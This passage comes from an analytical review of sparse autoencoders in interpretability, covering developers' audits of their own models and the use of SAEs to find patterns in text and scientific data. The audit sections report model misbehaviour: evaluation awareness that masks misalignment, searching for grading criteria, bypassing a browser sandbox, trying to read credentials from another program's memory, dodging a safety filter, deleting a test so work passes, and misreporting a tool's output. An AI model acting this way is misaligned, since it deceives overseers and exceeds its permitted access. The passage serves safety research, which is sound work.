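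Wu and Che give one example in which no behaviour was planted. They compared Qwen 2.5 with an atlas of four models trained in the West and found a group of latents for emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and appeals to law and order over individual rights. Suppressing these latents lowered the share of political prompts that Qwen declined to answer from 100 to 64 per cent. On a separate set of social questions, the share of answers framed around law and order fell from 100 to 42 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that the latents influence how Qwen discusses politics, but there is no list of Qwen's real biases to show what the method missed. Wu and Che acknowledge that the finding also depends on the choice of models. If the atlas included models with similar training, the same framing might appear normal. If all four models shared a fault, the comparison would tend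 to hide that fault in the new model too.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones, and describes a test on behaviour that nobody planted. According to Anthropic's post on the work, a language model reads a transcript and a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change the target model's behaviour, then judges whether the claim is true. Some judges also had an SAE or another tool that reads the target's activations, but none of them did better than a judge with only the transcript. Because the judges had a specific claim to check, the test did not measure whether an SAE can suggest a behaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

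## Developers' use of sparse features to examine their own models

Developers have their models' weights and training data, so they can use SAEs to study behaviour that nobody planted. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of doing this. They chose which cases to report, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the models and dictionaries are private.

### OpenAI's toxic persona latent

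In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single area, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

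Bad car advice and bank robbery have little in common, so the researchers looked for a change inside the model that could connect them. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text, and compared the latents before and after fine-tuning. This kind of comparison is called model diffing, and theirs had four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, and calculate how much each latent's average activation rose.
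2. Keep the 1,000 latents that rose most.
3. Steer the original model with each of these, and keep the latents that cause the most misaligned answers while making no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.
4. Read the text that activates the remaining latents.

Ten latents remained. The most effective one fires on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Most of the others concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

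Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining. Imitating a character who gives bad advice helps the model predict the fine-tuning examples, so training strengthens that character along with everything else the character might say. Some evidence for this doesn't depend on the SAE. When they used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

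The rise in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. But the researchers had ranked the latents by how much their activations rose in nine of those same misaligned models, which makes the separation weaker evidence. They also tested steering on the prompts they had used to choose the latents.

In the experiment with mixed training data, misaligned answers first appeared when bad examples made up 25 per cent of the data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The toxic persona latent was already clearly more active at 5 per cent, when the model still scored zero on the behavioural test. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the same test but was more deceptive on others. A developer who knew to watch this latent could have spotted a problem that the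 main test missed.

Finding the right latent is harder when developers don't already know the problem. Wang and colleagues tried ranking latents by how much their activation rose on the fine-tuning data, without using the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, a short enough list for a person to read. But they had no similar way to find which latents cause an unknown misbehaviour, because testing for that requires prompts that elicit it. They also call their case relatively easy, because the behaviour was conspicuous and the fine-tuning was brief.

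The researchers report that the SAE helped them make progress faster than simpler methods, but they don't measure the difference. An obvious baseline would be to subtract the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's and steer with the result. That vector might control the misbehaviour just as well, but it wouldn't come with examples to read, and the researchers arrived at the idea of a persona by reading examples.

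The researchers remedied the misalignment with further fine-tuning, which doesn't use the SAE. They took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent misaligned, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

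### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The audit came to focus on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer in the results than it is. Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, but it might also recognise one without mentioning it.

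Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a model snapshot saved partway through post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). It checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then looked for latents that had become more active between an early snapshot and the final model. On artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the latent whose activity rose most was labelled "fake or suspicious content". Anthropic measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests can't explain the rise.

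The top ten latents for those scenarios also included ones for word fragments, JavaScript code and the colons in a data format. A person still had to decide which latents mattered, and Anthropic hand-wrote labels to replace the automatic ones for the latents it selected. The comparison had useful controls. Latents changed little on pretraining text, and the large changes on ordinary chat questions mostly concerned formatting.

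Anthropic tested whether evaluation awareness affects behaviour by steering the model against 14 vectors. Ten were the decoder directions of latents for topics such as fiction, fakery and simulations. The other four were contrastive vectors, each the difference between the model's activations on two matched prompts. One pair of prompts was "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

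Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in over 80 per cent of 100 scenarios and never took a misaligned action. Suppressing any of the vectors made these remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, usually in 1 to 5 per cent of scenarios and at most in 8 or 9 per cent. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in about 11 per cent of scenarios without steering.

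Anthropic also steered with ten random latents, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random latents reduced the remarks less and led to no misaligned actions. General damage to the model therefore probably does not explain the largest effects, although a rate of 1 per cent represents only one scenario. The random latents are a weaker control for the contrastive vectors, because those vectors varied in length. Effects also depended on the test. Suppression led to misaligned actions in at most a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and in none about financial crime.

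The experiment includes contrastive vectors, a simple alternative to SAE features that many SAE studies leave out. In longer simulated conversations, steering with either the "fake or suspicious content" latent or the "fictional scenario" vector increased several kinds of misbehaviour. Developers can make the "fictional scenario" vector from two sentences without training a dictionary, but they have to suspect evaluation awareness first. Anthropic already had reason to suspect it because the model was remarking on tests increasingly often.

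Another method found the same trend without looking at activations. It exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for each possible next token:

amplified score = final score + α × (final score − earlier score)

If a token scores 3 in the final model and 1 in the earlier one, setting α to 1 adds the difference of 2, which raises the score to 5. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 made remarks about tests more frequent and often earlier.

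Anthropic tested how much the latents matter in normal use by checking whether four of them predicted which of 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier snapshot were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the latents predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly. Evaluation awareness, as these latents measure it, accounts for only a small part of the variation in behaviour. Anthropic concluded that developers need more realistic tests.

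### Checking the labels in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) combined SAE latents with attribution graphs and activation oracles. The oracles in AuditBench answered questions about activations, whereas Anthropic's is a copy of the model fine-tuned to describe the activation at a single token in free text. It is trained together with a second model, which is trained to reconstruct the activation from the description.

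One case shows why it is useful to check what latents' labels suggest with a second method. The model ran a tool that returned 492 when the right answer was 491, then told the user that the tool had returned 491. Latents for deception and software bugs were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to deceive. An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this answer outweighed the tool's. Deception latents fired after the model had written 491, so it may have represented its statement as false without having planned to mislead anyone.

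In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered a distressed user's English message in Russian. The message mentioned drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while the user's mother slept in the next room. A latent for Russia began firing at the word "next", before the mention of vodka, and the activation oracle's descriptions also mentioned Russian. When Anthropic looked for the same pattern in five transcripts with different languages, it counted mentions in the oracle's descriptions instead of using latents.

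Sometimes the model calculated one answer to a mathematics problem but kept writing another. In one case, it repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24, wrote complaints about typing 48, and finally answered 48. Such episodes often occurred when the training data contained a wrong answer. An attribution graph traced the 48 to a "say 48" latent that was active while the model read the problem. A latent for panic and anxiety also fired in such episodes, but it is a poor detector of them because it also fired in many long stretches of reasoning with no visible distress.

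Anthropic also monitored latents on a sample of training transcripts. One group of evaluation-awareness latents fired for a relevant reason on about 1 in 1,000 transcripts, and Anthropic used them to find several kinds of training task that triggered evaluation awareness. The model's output usually also mentioned that it might be in a test, so a text search might have found most of the same cases.

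Comparing snapshots, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, revealed no particularly worrying changes. For example, latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty, which was the aim of the training. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers inspected just the latents that changed most, and the dictionary may lack latents for other changes.

### Monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview

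Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes monitoring on a larger scale. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to the model, mainly because it can find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic trained the SAE on a post-training snapshot, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Anthropic chose latents by starting with a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). An automated system created pairs of texts that differed in one concept, and researchers used the pairs to find the matching latents. They added other latents that they noticed while reading transcripts.

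They then sampled transcripts from training and recorded each latent's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if any latent's value was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. This produces many false alarms. With 20 independent latents, for example, about 18 per cent of ordinary transcripts would be flagged. A Claude model therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting groups, such as those where the model being studied was only reading about deception. Researchers read the most concerning of the rest.

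Anthropic gives three examples:

- A "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to score its work. It eventually found them.
- Latents for stealthy investigation and bypassing security fired when the model, which was supposed to work in a web browser, opened another program to run commands directly.
- A latent for guilt and shame fired when the model had to delete some files but, because of a bug, had no tool for deleting them. It emptied them instead.

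The third example is the best evidence for the latents' usefulness. Emptying the files looks like a sensible workaround, and it produced a valid solution. Anthropic worried that rewarding an action the model represents as wrong could teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere. But this interpretation depends on the latent's label being right in an unusual context, and no reported experiment tests it.

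The company says it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring revealed, so the latents had practical value. It never used the latents' activations as a training signal. Doing so could have taught the model to avoid triggering them while behaving just as badly.

Anthropic hasn't shown that its monitoring needed an SAE. It could also have trained a linear probe on the text pairs it used to identify each latent, and probes matched or outperformed latents in most of the earlier comparisons. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the same transcripts such probes would have flagged, or how many a language model would have found by reading the text.

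### What steering changed

Anthropic examined transcripts in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview took reckless actions. In one, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials it needed. It searched the system for them and finally tried to read them from another program's memory. A latent for "unsafe and risky code" fired from time to time and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

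Steering against this latent made the model stop looking for credentials and try ordinary methods. Steering towards it also reduced the searching, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other scenarios, moderate steering towards such a latent increased the bad behaviour, and stronger steering led to refusals. Anthropic suggests these latents represent both the forbidden action and disapproval of it.

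A latent's label can be a poor guide to how it affects the model's behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues clamped an unsafe code latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote a program with a security flaw. In Mythos Preview, a latent with a similar label could make the model more cautious. Someone who saw that latent become more active during training couldn't tell from that alone whether the model was getting safer.

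Anthropic tested how SAE latents and two kinds of contrastive vector affect destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Emotion vectors come from stories about characters who feel a particular emotion, and persona vectors come from prompting the model to adopt different personalities. The contrastive vectors had the clearest effects. Steering towards calm emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering towards frustration or caution did the opposite.

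Individual latents also did little to explain how training had changed the model. Their effects on behaviour often changed during post-training, and Anthropic found no clear relationship between a latent's effect and the change in its activity. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases or commands was enough to find examples that had rewarded the behaviour.

### Activation verbalisers

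By the time of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic was calling its activation oracles "activation verbalisers". They can describe a combination of ideas in a sentence, whereas a latent has one short label and exists only if the SAE has learned it. But their descriptions can also include made-up details. Anthropic gives more weight to an idea when it appears in the descriptions of several tokens.

Latents and verbalisers sometimes gave different impressions of the same event. In one transcript, a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script, so the model planned to have the user add it later. Latents for secrecy and policy violations fired, but the verbaliser described the workaround as legitimate in the model's view. Anthropic suggests that the latents reflected the evasion but not a belief that it was wrong. This is plausible, but the transcript provides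 no independent way to check it.

In another example, the model was told to make failing tests pass without changing the test files. Its solution broke a test that had passed, so it deleted that test. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader on about a tenth of the tokens, although the model never mentioned one. A latent for knowingly breaking rules fired when the model deleted the test, but the researchers found no latent for awareness of a grader. They trusted the verbaliser and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the concept. They did not test whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour.

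If they are right, an SAE missed a safety-relevant concept in practice, which also weakens another conclusion in the same card. An earlier version of the model was told not to look at records containing the answer to its task, but its search was too broad and displayed the answer anyway. No concerning latents were active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that it saw the answer by accident. The evidence about what the model did next is stronger, because its reasoning included ways to make its answer look less suspicious.

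The card presents all these methods together, which makes it easy to credit SAEs with results that came from something else:

| Result for Mythos Preview | Method behind it |
|---|---|
| Suspicious transcripts found during training | SAE latents, then filtering by a language model and people |
| Less searching for credentials under steering | An SAE latent |
| More or fewer destructive actions under steering | Emotion and persona vectors |
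| Evaluation awareness in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns in simulated audits | Activation verbaliser and a language model judging the text |
| More misaligned behaviour when evaluation awareness is suppressed | Contrastive vectors |
| Unspoken reasoning about graders | Activation verbaliser |

The 7.6 per cent figure excludes the 9.4 per cent of turns that were ambiguous. In most of the turns it counts, the model did not mention a test. Anthropic also built a contrastive probe for evaluation awareness, but its readings were noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's. Both methods clearly picked out some of the same transcripts, but the true rate is uncertain. In ordinary coding sessions inside the company, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed signs of evaluation awareness.

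Anthropic had already moved away from SAEs in its steering experiments on evaluation awareness with Opus 4.6. It suppressed four contrastive vectors and compared them with control vectors from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Only one of the four had a substantial effect in simulated audits, mostly making the model more willing to help with misuse. The Mythos Preview experiments used the same kind of control, and the three vectors tested led to moderate increases in misaligned behaviour.

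The result for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was more worrying. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, suppressing the model's representations of evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than in earlier models, and Anthropic had not fully resolved the issue before release. Anthropic had asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of the card's alignment section. The review, quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, listed this finding among the concerns that had received the most attention inside the company. If Anthropic used contrastive vectors again, as it had for the previous two models, the finding supports examining models' internals before release but provides little evidence about SAEs.

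## Finding unknown patterns in text and scientific data

People can also use SAEs to study a collection of text instead of a model. They run the text through any language model that has an SAE, record which latents fire, and look for latents linked to something they care about, such as how many people clicked on a headline. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are much better suited to this kind of search than to the tasks they have done badly on.

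### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng and colleagues sort tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. The concept is an input when someone has already named it, as in detecting basketball players, making a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge or removing knowledge about bioweapons. It is an output when the researcher is trying to find it, as in asking what makes people click on a headline. Such a concept is "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher could not have said beforehand that it answers the question. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks.

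The negative results on probing, steering and unlearning all involve known concepts. Work on unknown concepts, as Peng and colleagues classify it, includes hypothesis generation, described below, and the circuit tracing in which Lindsey and colleagues found the planned rhyme. Peng and colleagues suggest that the results might divide this way because probing and steering already have good methods that don't need an SAE. Those methods can't list concepts that nobody has named, whereas an SAE's dictionary provides a list short enough to search.

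Unreliable latents can also be useful for discovery. A latent that fires on only half of the headlines that express surprise is a poor detector, but it may still correlate with clicks strongly enough for a researcher to notice. The researcher can then ignore the latent and have a language model label every headline for surprise. This catches false discoveries, but it can't recover missed ones, because a concept without a latent never becomes a candidate for checking.

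### Finding faults in datasets

While preparing their test of harmful intent, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best distinguished their harmless prompts (from the Alpaca dataset) from their harmful ones (from HarmBench). One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The researchers were unsure they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data.

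Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in two datasets. The first, CoLA, is an established set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the label did look ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the result differed from the label in 25 per cent of cases. That figure may be too high, since an earlier check with native speakers found 13 per cent disagreement. The second dataset was for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A latent that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

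Kantamneni and colleagues then found both faults with logistic regression on the raw activations. Most of the sentences that the regression classified as ungrammatical, but that were labelled grammatical, were in fact ungrammatical. When they ran the human-or-ChatGPT classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. So an SAE wasn't necessary in either case. But they already knew what was wrong when they tried the simpler method, which made the faults easier to spot. They also point out that a classifier gives one direction to inspect, while an SAE can separate several independent patterns.

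On CoLA, the latent also did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, probably because a classifier with thousands of weights can learn the labelling errors and one that uses a single latent mostly can't. But all the classifiers agreed with the vote about equally often overall, so the latent must have done worse than logistic regression on the correctly labelled sentences.

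### Generating hypotheses about text

The most thorough test of discovery is *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, in which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called HypotheSAEs. It starts with texts that each have a known outcome, such as a restaurant review and its star rating, and has three steps:

1. Turn each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and train an SAE on the embeddings. The SAE needs only about a thousand latents, because it has to describe one kind of text instead of all language.
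2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with an L1 penalty strong enough to leave only the desired number of latents, such as 20.
3. Show a language model texts that activate each remaining latent strongly and weakly, and ask what distinguishes them. The answer is the hypothesis.

The second step selects a latent, but the researcher wants a statement in words, and the two may not match. Movva and colleagues worked out how much the mismatch can cost. Let Z be 1 when the latent fires and Ẑ be 1 when the text fits the label. For an outcome Y between 0 and 1, they define the separation score as

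S(Z) = |average Y when Z = 1 − average Y when Z = 0|

and S(Ẑ) in the same way. They prove that

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts with Z = 0 and Ẑ = 0)

Precision and recall measure how well the label and the latent agree. If the label and the latent each apply to 5 per cent of texts and precision and recall are both 0.9, δ is about 0.105. If the latent's separation is 0.30, the label's separation must then be at least 0.195. But the significant headline hypotheses had separations of only 0.09 to 0.26. At 0.15, precision and recall would have to exceed 0.86 for the formula to guarantee that the label has any separation. Accurate labels therefore matter, but researchers still need to test the labels themselves on new data.

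Movva and colleagues compared methods of generating hypotheses on three datasets: pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers, Yelp restaurant reviews, and speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and GPT-4o-mini marked which held-out texts fitted each one. The researchers then counted how many hypotheses still predicted the outcome when all 20 were in the same regression.

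| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Cost and time for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29, 18 minutes |
| NLParam (labels the neurons of a network trained on the outcome) | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92, 15 hours |
| BERTopic (sorts texts into topics) | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19, 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC (asks a language model directly) | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02, 10 hours |

The two expensive methods have a language model read every training text for every hypothesis, so for the speeches they used only 20,000 training examples, while HypotheSAEs used 114,000. HypotheSAEs needs a language model only to label and check the few latents it has selected.

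The comparison with asking a language model directly is somewhat uneven. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini, its default, to propose hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to write labels. Language models have also improved considerably since early 2025, so a current model might find more when asked directly.

A significant hypothesis may still be uninteresting. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was the strongest sign of a Republican speech, probably because Republicans held the majority and managed the Senate's schedule. Six of the 15 review hypotheses are about bad service or rude staff. HypoGeniC predicted the ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but Movva and colleagues object that some of HypoGeniC's best hypotheses, such as disappointment with the whole experience, nearly restate the rating.

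Their best evidence of new findings comes from adding their hypotheses to what earlier studies had found. A list of 300 phrases from a well-known study of congressional speech predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 hypotheses from a larger run raised it to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant. For headlines, they started with five hypotheses that other researchers had generated with a language model and checked with people. Adding their own 15 raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

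These patterns are still correlations. Upworthy assigned headlines to readers at random, so its data can show that one headline caused more clicks than another. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, so it is often unclear which difference was responsible. A pattern can also reverse between groups. For example, a phrase might attract clicks on political stories and lose them on others. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to such cases by accounting for the groups when selecting latents.

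### Comparing collections of text

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an existing SAE instead of training one for each dataset. They chose Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, which has 61,521 labelled latents and was also used in AuditBench. For each document, they recorded every latent's highest activation. Co-authors Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda had also worked on Google DeepMind's negative results.

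One way to compare two collections is to calculate how much more often each latent fires in one than in the other. The first tests of this method used film descriptions from different genres and answers written in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five latents with the real difference, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for a related idea. The average score was 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone.

They then compared chatbots' answers to the same 1,000 prompts. Grok-4, for example, stood out for noting ambiguities in questions. As a baseline, they had a language model describe the differences between pairs of answers, then summarise or group its descriptions. When a language model checked every answer for the differences each method had found, those from the SAE method were larger on average. The baselines cost two to eight times as much, based on the number of tokens used. The SAE method also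 used a language model, to relabel the top 200 latents and turn them into at most ten hypotheses, but it saved money mainly by giving the language model less to read.

The method can also find concepts that occur together unexpectedly. Jiang and colleagues scored pairs of latents by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln(p₁₂ / (p₁ × p₂)) / (−ln p₁₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of documents in which each latent fires, and p₁₂ is the share in which both fire. The score is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always fire together. Rare pairs can score highly. In 1,000 documents, two latents that each fire in ten and fire together in five score 0.74, while two that each fire in 500 and fire together in 300 score 0.15. The researchers kept high-scoring pairs with dissimilar labels, to avoid obvious ones such as "dog" and "pet".

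Researchers hid ten artificial documents among 990 ordinary ones. The artificial documents had odd combinations of traits, such as Croatian text full of emojis. The SAE method found the combinations, while a language model that read the whole collection found them in only some shuffled versions of it.

Jiang and colleagues also examined real data, using 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning of the open model Tulu 3. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with latents for "hope" in the answers, because many answers to maths problems included "I hope it is correct". They then gave Tulu new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase, even using it on some coding problems with several parts and a named character. Their language-model baseline had missed the pattern. Simply counting common phrases in the answers to maths problems might have found it, and the phrase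 also appears in the instructions that Tulu's developers published for generating the data.

### Protein and genome models

The same approach can work on scientific data. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text, and researchers can train SAEs on their activations. Peng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Adams and colleagues that found latents in these models that predict properties including thermostability, a protein's resistance to heat. They also cite work on Evo 2, a model of genomes.

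Peng and colleagues describe the protein results as a source of hypotheses about how structure encodes function. These are much harder to confirm than hypotheses about headlines, because a language model can't check them just by reading the protein. Related proteins share many amino acids by descent, so a latent might predict heat resistance only because it activates on a family that happens to be heat-resistant. Researchers could check whether it still predicts heat resistance in families left out of the analysis, then change the relevant amino acids in the laboratory and measure the effect. Checking whether a latent matches a site that biologists have already catalogued is easier and can show that the latent is meaningful, but it doesn't identify anything new.

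### Whether the distinction predicts anything

Peng and colleagues first published their argument in June 2025, after the main results it classifies, so its agreement with those results doesn't test it. One of the two main successes they cite, HypotheSAEs, is also their own work. Later results are a better test, and they are mixed.

Jiang and colleagues' text comparisons fit the prediction. But SAEs also matched or beat the other search methods overall in searches for a known concept, where the task was to find documents with a named property, such as a model stuck in a loop. In the loop example, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE found one that was repeating itself. The earlier success at suppressing regular expressions also involved a known concept.

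AuditBench is the most serious counterexample. Its agents were looking for unknown behaviour, which should have suited SAEs, yet the SAE tool helped little. The tool used the same Goodfire SAE as Jiang and colleagues, so the choice of dictionary alone can't explain why they did better. A more likely reason is that they could rank the latents by comparing two collections, while the AuditBench tool offered no such comparison. Movva and colleagues also had something to rank latents by, in their case clicks and ratings, as did OpenAI, which compared a model before and after fine-tuning.

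If that is right, an SAE is most useful when researchers don't know the concept in advance but have an outcome or a contrast to search with. This claim is narrower than the original one and easier to test. However, Peng and colleagues allow that SAEs may also prove useful for known concepts, so success with known concepts would not refute their view. If an SAE failed to discover something, supporters could blame a poor dictionary.

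### How to count a discovery

A search through thousands of latents will find apparent patterns even when none are real. If none of Goodfire's 61,521 labelled latents were related to an outcome, about 3,000 would still pass a significance test at the 5 per cent level. A search for correlations between latents would cover 1.9 billion pairs. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines SAE-based hypothesis generation with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses. Movva and colleagues used a simpler safeguard. They chose 20 hypotheses using one part of the data, tested only those on another part, and lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025 to account for the 20 tests.

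Jiang and colleagues checked their chatbot comparisons less strictly. A language model confirmed the differences, but in the same answers that had suggested them. This catches a bad label, but it doesn't show that the difference would appear with new prompts. For the Tulu finding, Jiang and colleagues did write new prompts, and the model they were testing still used the phrase.

A discovery should count in favour of SAEs only if simpler methods miss it. For hypotheses about labelled text, researchers can run topic models and language models on the same data and compare the results, as Movva and colleagues did. The question-mark latent has no such comparison, and neither do most of the developers' discoveries about their own models. Running a baseline afterwards helps only partly, because the researchers already know what to look for. In a better test, researchers would plant several faults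 in a dataset and give it to analysts who don't know what the faults are. Some analysts would have an SAE, and others would have only a classifier and its strongest examples.
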